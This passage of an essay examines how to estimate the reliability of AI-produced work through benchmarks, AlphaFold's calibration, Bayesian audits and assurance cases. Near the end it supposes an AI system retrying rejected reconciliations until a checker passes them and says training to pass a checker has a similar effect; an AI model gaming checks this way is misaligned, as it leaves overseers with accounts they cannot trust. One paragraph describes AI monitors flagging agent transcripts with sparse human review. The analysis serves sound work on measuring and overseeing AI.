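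Tests also reject some correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4%), or 16% of the full set, had tests with this fault, for example because a test requires a function name that the task description never mentions. The true share of the full set could be higher, because the auditors didn't examine the problems that models usually solve. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises their scores.

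False rejections, false acceptances and remembered answers therefore all affect a score on such a benchmark, and their effects can partly cancel out. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, which it has since audited too. Replacing a benchmark removes the remembered answers for a while, but it removes faulty tests only if somebody checks the new tests by hand.

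### Blind trials in protein structure prediction

Biologists have for years used an AI system to predict the shapes of proteins. They cannot follow its reasoning, but they had good grounds for using it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape by experiment can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, a trial called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well computers can predict these shapes.

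The organisers collect proteins whose unpublished shapes experimenters have just worked out or are about to work out. Each team receives the amino-acid sequences and submits its predictions by a deadline. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental shapes. The teams can't look up the answers or choose the proteins, and the results include every team's failures.

In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a protein structure prediction contest. CASP scores each prediction from 0 to 100, roughly by the share of amino acids placed close to their true positions, and scores around 90 are comparable with experiment. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest group of proteins. Its median error in backbone position was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team. Nobody could explain in detail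 how the network reached its predictions, but after the contest most of the field accepted that it worked.

AlphaFold also gives each part of a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100. *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) compared these scores with the measured accuracy for 10,795 protein chains whose structures had appeared after the training data ended. The two were nearly equal on average, but their correlation was 0.76, so an individual score can be well off. The scores are still much better than the stated confidence of the language models that Choi and colleagues tested. Most of those models were overconfident by at least 10 percentage points on questions with images.

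Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) made a stricter comparison in *AlphaFold Predictions Are Valuable Hypotheses and Accelerate but Do Not Replace Experimental Structure Determination*. About 10% of the amino acids with a confidence above 90 were more than 2 ångströms from their position in the experimental structure, compared with 77% of those below 70. Higher confidence therefore indicated greater accuracy, but an error of 2 ångströms can ruin the design of a drug that has to fit into a small pocket, so a 10% error rate in the top category is high for such uses.

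AlphaFold's confidence ratings are less useful for proteins that differ from most of the known ones. Some proteins, for example, switch between two stable shapes. Chakravarty and Porter tested AlphaFold on 98 of these in *AlphaFold2 Fails to Predict Protein Fold Switching* (2022). It predicted only one of the two shapes in 94% of cases, and its confidence was moderate or high for 74% of the amino acids in the switching regions. A biologist with only the prediction would have had no warning that a second shape existed.

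### What a record can support

With a complete record of a system's successes and failures, readers can estimate how often it will succeed at similar tasks. If Google DeepMind had published only the 13 answers that held up, Aletheia's record on Erdős problems would look perfect. Feng and colleagues also counted the failures, so a mathematician can see that 6.5% of the graded candidate solutions answered the intended question, and that Aletheia produced such a solution for 1.9% of the problems.

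OpenAI's October release contains only some of the data needed for this calculation. The 372 families amount to about 9% of the 4,000 problems, but OpenAI has not published the problems its model failed to solve, or how many wrong proofs it found and discarded. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the failures. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the problems itself, because a few are so specialised that nobody at OpenAI is likely to have thought of them. A system's success rate on problems it chose itself would be a poor guide to its success on problems chosen by others.

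Selection can also make AI systems look worse than they are. Researchers tend to audit where they expect trouble, as OpenAI did when it audited the SWE-bench problems that its models failed. A study that finds nothing wrong is also less likely to attract attention.

Errors that surface late are a problem even for an honest and complete record. Suppose that half of all errors come to light within a time H of publication, half of the rest within another H, and so on. If the volume of published work doubles every D, the share of all errors that people have found so far settles at

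share found = D / (D + H)

If it takes a year to find half the errors in a body of work, and output doubles every four months, the share of errors found so far is 4/(4 + 12), or one quarter. The true number of errors is then four times the known number. Waiting doesn't raise this share, because new and barely examined work arrives faster than people find the errors in the old. Auditors can avoid this problem by calculating the error rate only from results that are at least a few years old, but few people still use the AI systems that produced them.

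Frequent model changes also limit the record. Suppose a team audits 100 results a month, finds no errors, and changes to a new model every two months. By the rule of three, its 200 clean checks support an error rate of at most 1.5% for the current model. The team can never get a much lower limit from this evidence alone, however many years it continues. Earlier models' results help only to the extent that the team has reason to think the new model is no worse at the same tasks. People also tend to give better models harder work, which lowers the base rate of correct results.

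AlphaFold 2 avoided most of these problems. It stayed the same for years after its release, and experimenters kept publishing structures that anyone could compare with its predictions. Outsiders have no record for the model behind the 722 manuscripts, because OpenAI has not released it. According to Engadget, Sutherland told Scientific American that claims about what a single agent solved from one prompt should count as unverified until people can repeat the results.

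An organisation that delegates a lot of work to AI can run its own small version of CASP. Before assigning each task, it would record the task, the model version and the check it plans to use, and it would keep the entry even if the attempt fails. It would occasionally include a task that its own experts have already finished but not shared. A year later it would recheck a random sample of the accepted results, since some of the errors will have surfaced by then.

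## Combining the evidence into one estimate

Someone deciding whether to use AI-written work often has several kinds of evidence, such as a record of past work, an AI checker's verdicts and a small human audit. How to combine them depends on whether the work consists of many separate items or a single result. The numbers in the two worked examples below are invented.

### Two thousand reconciliations

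A financial reconciliation compares two records of the same money, such as a ledger and a bank statement, and accounts for any difference. Suppose an AI system writes 2,000 of them for a firm, which has this evidence:

| Evidence | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Base rate, from 500 similar reconciliations last year | b = 0.90 |
| Share of correct items the AI checker accepts | s = 0.96 |
| Share of wrong items the AI checker accepts | f = 0.25 |
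| Human audit of 150 randomly chosen accepted items | 6 wrong |

By the formula for a passed check, the checker should accept 1,728 of the 1,800 correct reconciliations and 50 of the 200 wrong ones, so 2.8% of the 1,778 accepted items should be wrong. The audit found six errors in a sample of 150, or 4%. The two figures are compatible, because with a true error rate of 2.8%, a sample of that size would contain six or more errors about a quarter of the time.

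To combine them, the firm has to decide how much weight to give the calculated error rate of 2.8%. That rate relies on last year's work, so suppose the firm gives it the same weight as an audit of 100 items that found 2.8 errors. Adding the real audit gives 8.8 errors in 250 items, or 3.5%. The probability that an accepted reconciliation is correct is then about 0.965, with a 95% interval of 0.939 to 0.984 (from a standard Bayesian calculation with a beta distribution). The weight of 100 is a judgement, but it has little effect on the result here. Ignoring the calculated rate gives an error rate of 4.0%, and giving it a weight of 500 gives 3.1%.

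The auditors correct the six errors they found, but no person has checked 1,628 of the accepted items. If the firm releases all 1,628, it should expect about 57 to be wrong, with an interval of 26 to 100. This assumes that the auditors redo each reconciliation they check from the original records and miss no errors.

### Whether more checking pays

Suppose a full check takes 20 minutes. Checking the 222 rejected items takes 74 hours and should find about 150 errors, or one every half hour. Checking the 1,628 remaining accepted items takes 543 hours and should find about 57, or one every nine and a half hours. The firm should check the rejected items first. A full check of the accepted ones is worthwhile only if an error takes at least nine and a half hours longer to fix after release than before.

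The firm could also check the accepted items more quickly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a model of how long to spend. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, and each further minute of looking has the same chance of success, a reviewer who looks for V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). Let c be the cost of an error that gets through and R the cost of repairing one in time. Checking then pays only if the error rate is above

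κ / (c − R)

and above that threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(error rate / threshold).

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so the threshold is 0.85%. Even the low end of the interval for the accepted reconciliations' error rate, 1.6%, is above this threshold, so some checking of them would save more time than it takes. If the error rate is 3.5%, the best checking time is about 7 minutes per item. This would take 193 hours, find about 44 of the 57 errors and save the firm about 235 hours net. Checking each item for 20 minutes would find nearly all of the errors but save only about 10 hours net.

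A better AI system doesn't reduce the share of errors that get through as long as its error rate stays above the threshold, because reviewers respond by spending less time on each item. To justify not checking at all, the firm would need 352 clean audits in a row to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. The exact formulas depend on Lijo's assumption about how long errors take to find, but under any such assumption, reviewers who trust the AI too much work faster and miss at least as many errors. Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in short financial briefs. When told that the system drafting the briefs made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The experiment used only one model and no human reviewers.

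### One program instead of 2,000 items

Suppose instead that the AI system delivers one program for all of the firm's future reconciliations. Say 40% of such programs have no serious error, and the firm's tests pass 95% of those and 10% of the others. The probability that a program that passes has no serious error is then 0.38/(0.38 + 0.06), or about 0.864.

An audit adds very little to this estimate. If the program has 3,000 functions and one of them is faulty, an auditor who reads 150 at random has a 5% chance of reading the faulty one. A clean audit therefore raises the probability only from 0.864 to 0.870, although it may take as long as the audit of 150 reconciliations.

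The tests also compare the program only with its specification. If the firm is 90% sure that a program meeting the specification would do what the firm needs, the probability that this one does is 0.870 × 0.90, or 0.78. A machine-checked proof could raise the 0.870 almost to 1, but the product would still be at most 0.90. The firm would therefore gain more from having accountants review the specification than from reading more functions.

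The estimate also depends heavily on the base rate. It would be 0.64 with a base rate of 20% instead of 40%, and 0.84 with a base rate of 60%. With 2,000 separate items, an audit would soon show if the base rate was badly wrong, but with a single program the firm has no sample to correct it with.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for turning such a probability into an overall risk. If P is the probability that the argument for relying on a system is right, then

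risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the firm expects to lose $1,000 a year if the program works as intended and $200,000 if it doesn't. With P at 0.78, the expected loss is about $45,000 a year, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the program doesn't work as intended. More precise estimates of how well the program performs when it works would hardly change the result.

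### Why doubts cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying 0.870 by 0.90 was right because the program has to meet the specification and the specification has to be right. But multiplying the doubts left by two pieces of evidence is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, gives 0.5%, so confidence would be 99.5%. But if static analysis only rules out problems that testing has already ruled out, confidence stays at 95%. The gap is wider when each piece of evidence is weak. Two pieces that each give 49% confidence give 74% together if they are independent, but without that assumption the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

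In the reconciliation example, the AI checker and the human auditors might use the same outdated list of bank fees. They would then accept the same wrong items, and the estimate of 3.5% would be too low no matter how many items the auditors checked.

Safety engineers have studied this problem as two-legged arguments, in which two different lines of evidence support the same claim. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England used one for the software that shuts the reactor down. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives a simple example with one leg based on testing and one on proof. The testing leg assumes, for example, that the tests resemble real use, and the proof leg that the specification is right. Each leg's set of assumptions has a 10% chance of being false. If its assumptions hold,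 the proof leg is certain, but the testing leg still has a 10% chance of being wrong. Testing alone therefore gives 81% confidence and proof alone gives 90%.

The confidence from both legs together depends on how often both sets of assumptions are false at once. Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate the first row below, and the same formula gives the other two:

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from both legs |
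|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 98.1% |
| 5% | 94.5% |
| 10% (always false together) | 90% |

In the last row, the tests add nothing to the proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is rarely believable, because finding one false assumption suggests that the engineers misunderstood the system more generally.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models this dependence in more detail. In the model, the check that decides whether a test has passed is more likely to be wrong when the specification is wrong. In one example, testing and proof each leave a doubt of 12% when used alone. If the two doubts were independent, multiplying them would give 1.4%. The model gives 4.5% after both, which is still a large improvement on 12%.

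Littlewood and Wright also found that a successful proof can lower confidence. In one example, 10,006 tests without a failure raise confidence in the system from 80% to 99.96%, and a successful proof then lowers it to 96.7%. They assume that a program always passes verification against a wrong specification. In this example, it would have less than a 1% chance of passing against a correct one, so a successful proof is evidence that the specification is wrong. They doubt that real experts would hold the beliefs needed to produce this result. The result may be more plausible for AI-written proofs, because a mistake in a formal statement sometimes makes it much easier to prove.

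### Assurance cases and confirmation bias

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim about a system. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. Its usual parts, which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists, would look like this for the reconciliations:

- **Claim:** at least 93% of the accepted reconciliations are correct.
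- **Evidence:** the base rate, the checker's error rates and the audit of 150 items.
- **Argument:** the calculation that combines them.
- **Side claims:** the conditions under which the argument works, such as that the auditors drew the 150 items at random.
- **Defeaters:** reasons to doubt any of this, such as an outdated list of bank fees.

A probability alone would hide the side claims and defeaters. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend judging a case by its logic, by probability, by how well it withstands objections, and by the risks that remain. In their later report, they calculate probabilities only after the argument has passed the logical check. Otherwise, an average over 20 subclaims could be high even if one was almost certainly false.

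The best-known criticism of assurance cases is that they invite confirmation bias, because the people who write them usually want to show that the system is safe. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made this point in several papers, and Charles Haddon-Cave raised similar concerns in his official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), he found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only after they have finished the system, but they accept that confirmation bias is a real risk. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case without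 confirmation bias.

The same bias could easily affect the reconciliation estimate. A manager who wants to release the work might decide that two of the six errors were only matters of presentation. That would lower the audit's error rate from 4% to 2.7%, and each decision might look reasonable on its own.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that the people writing a case search for defeaters at every stage. They can also write a counter-case, which argues that the main claim is false. Outside reviewers help too, but they usually arrive near the end, when changes are expensive. For the reconciliations, the firm could ask someone to argue that more than 7% of the accepted items are wrong. That person would probably start by looking for a type of account that the AI system handles badly. The firm should also define what counts as an error before the audit begins.

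Some engineers measure progress by the number of defeaters they have resolved, for example nine out of ten. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this method doesn't define how much resolving each defeater should add to confidence. The one left unresolved may also matter more than the other nine together.

### The Checking Problem

A counter-case of this kind would have been useful with one of the AI models in *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026), a study of regulated financial work. The study ran four models on six document tasks, including extracting terms from fund documents, classifying clients and reconciling accounts. Each model did each task in three ways. In the plain version, it just did the task. In the second, it also had to cite its sources and state its confidence. In the third, it then checked its own work as well.

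One of the models was right on 92.7% of the scored elements across all six tasks but only 31.9% of those in reconciliation. It did about as well as guessing on whether an account reconciled, and much worse on the amount of the discrepancy. The overall average stayed high partly because each fund document contributed twelve easy fields, while each reconciliation had only two scored answers. The other three models scored between 91.7% and 98.6% on reconciliation, so the task was not too hard for AI.

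If the firm in the worked example had used this model and taken 0.927 as its base rate, it would have calculated a 0.98 probability that an accepted reconciliation was correct. With a base rate of 0.319 and the same checker, the probability is 0.64. These figures treat the share of correct elements as the share of correct reconciliations. The firm would have noticed the problem when an audit of 150 accepted items found about 54 errors instead of the expected 3, but someone with a single result from this model would have had no such warning.

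Ahuja also measured the *review burden*, the share of output that a person must still inspect. The aim was to leave at most 1% of the elements wrong. Reviewers would check the elements with the lowest stated confidence first, down to a cut-off that Ahuja set on half of the cases and tested on the other half:

| Version | Review burden | Error limit held |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 |
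| Sources and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Also checks its own work | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The plain version requires a complete review because it gives reviewers no way to decide what to skip. Ahuja concludes that only the self-checking version exceeded the error limit, but the table shows that the second version also exceeded it in 3 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The 44% is lower than the 47% minimum that Ahuja calculates with hindsight, so it is probably low partly because too many errors got through. A firm that used either version to skip half of its checks would need its own audit of the skipped half.

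The study is small, and one practitioner set the standards. Four of the tasks used artificial documents, which are cleaner than real ones, so real documents may need more review. Ahuja also reports an example of shared assumptions. The answer key for the client classification task contained a wrong answer, so two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third appeared perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Every automatic check passed, and Ahuja found the error only because the result looked implausible.

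At AI companies, people inspect a far smaller share of AI work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's reporting that people review about 50 transcripts of AI agents' work a week, or at most about 0.0001% of the total. The reviewers look for misbehaviour rather than ordinary errors, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Ahuja's. They also see only transcripts that an AI monitor has flagged, so their findings can't show how often the monitor misses misbehaviour. Reviewing even 50 randomly chosen transcripts a week would begin to measure that.

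### When to redo the estimate

The firm should redo its estimate when the producer, the tasks or the checker changes. After switching to a new model version, for example, it should repeat the audit and measure the checker's error rates again. If the firm has reason to think the new version is no worse, it might treat its old evidence as equivalent to 50 audited items instead of 250.

If only the mix of account types changes, the firm can reweight the error rates it has measured for each type. But a type that the AI system has never handled needs its own audit.

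A new incentive is easier to overlook. Suppose the firm stops checking the rejected reconciliations by hand and sends them back to the AI system, which may try up to five times to pass. If it never corrects the 150 wrong ones, and each try has an independent 25% chance of passing, about 114 of them will eventually pass. The error rate among accepted items would rise from the calculated 2.8% to about 8.4%, even though the model, the tasks and the checker have not changed. Training the AI system to pass this checker could have a similar effect.

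*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the assumptions behind each doubt and the reasons for dismissing it, so that reviewers know to reassess the doubt when circumstances change. For the reconciliations, the record might list the model version, the types of account, the date of the fee list and the number of tries allowed.

### When the answer is "not known"

Sometimes the evidence doesn't support a useful number. Suppose the firm will install the reconciliation program only if it is at least 80% likely to do what the firm needs, but nobody has kept a record of similar programs. A base rate of 5% gives an estimate of 31%, and a base rate of 60% gives 84%. If the firm can't rule out either base rate, it should report the reliability as unknown and explain what would settle the question. An estimate of 50% would be misleading because it would look like a measurement. The firm could still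 run the program alongside its existing process for a few months and compare the results, which would give it many separate items to check instead of one.

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case has failed if it contains a significant doubt that nobody can remove or reduce. A high probability elsewhere in the argument doesn't make up for that doubt.

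Bloomfield and Rushby give two historical examples of the risks of stating estimates in words and in numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, a misunderstanding that a number would have prevented. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, engineers worried about how the space shuttle's rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the danger.
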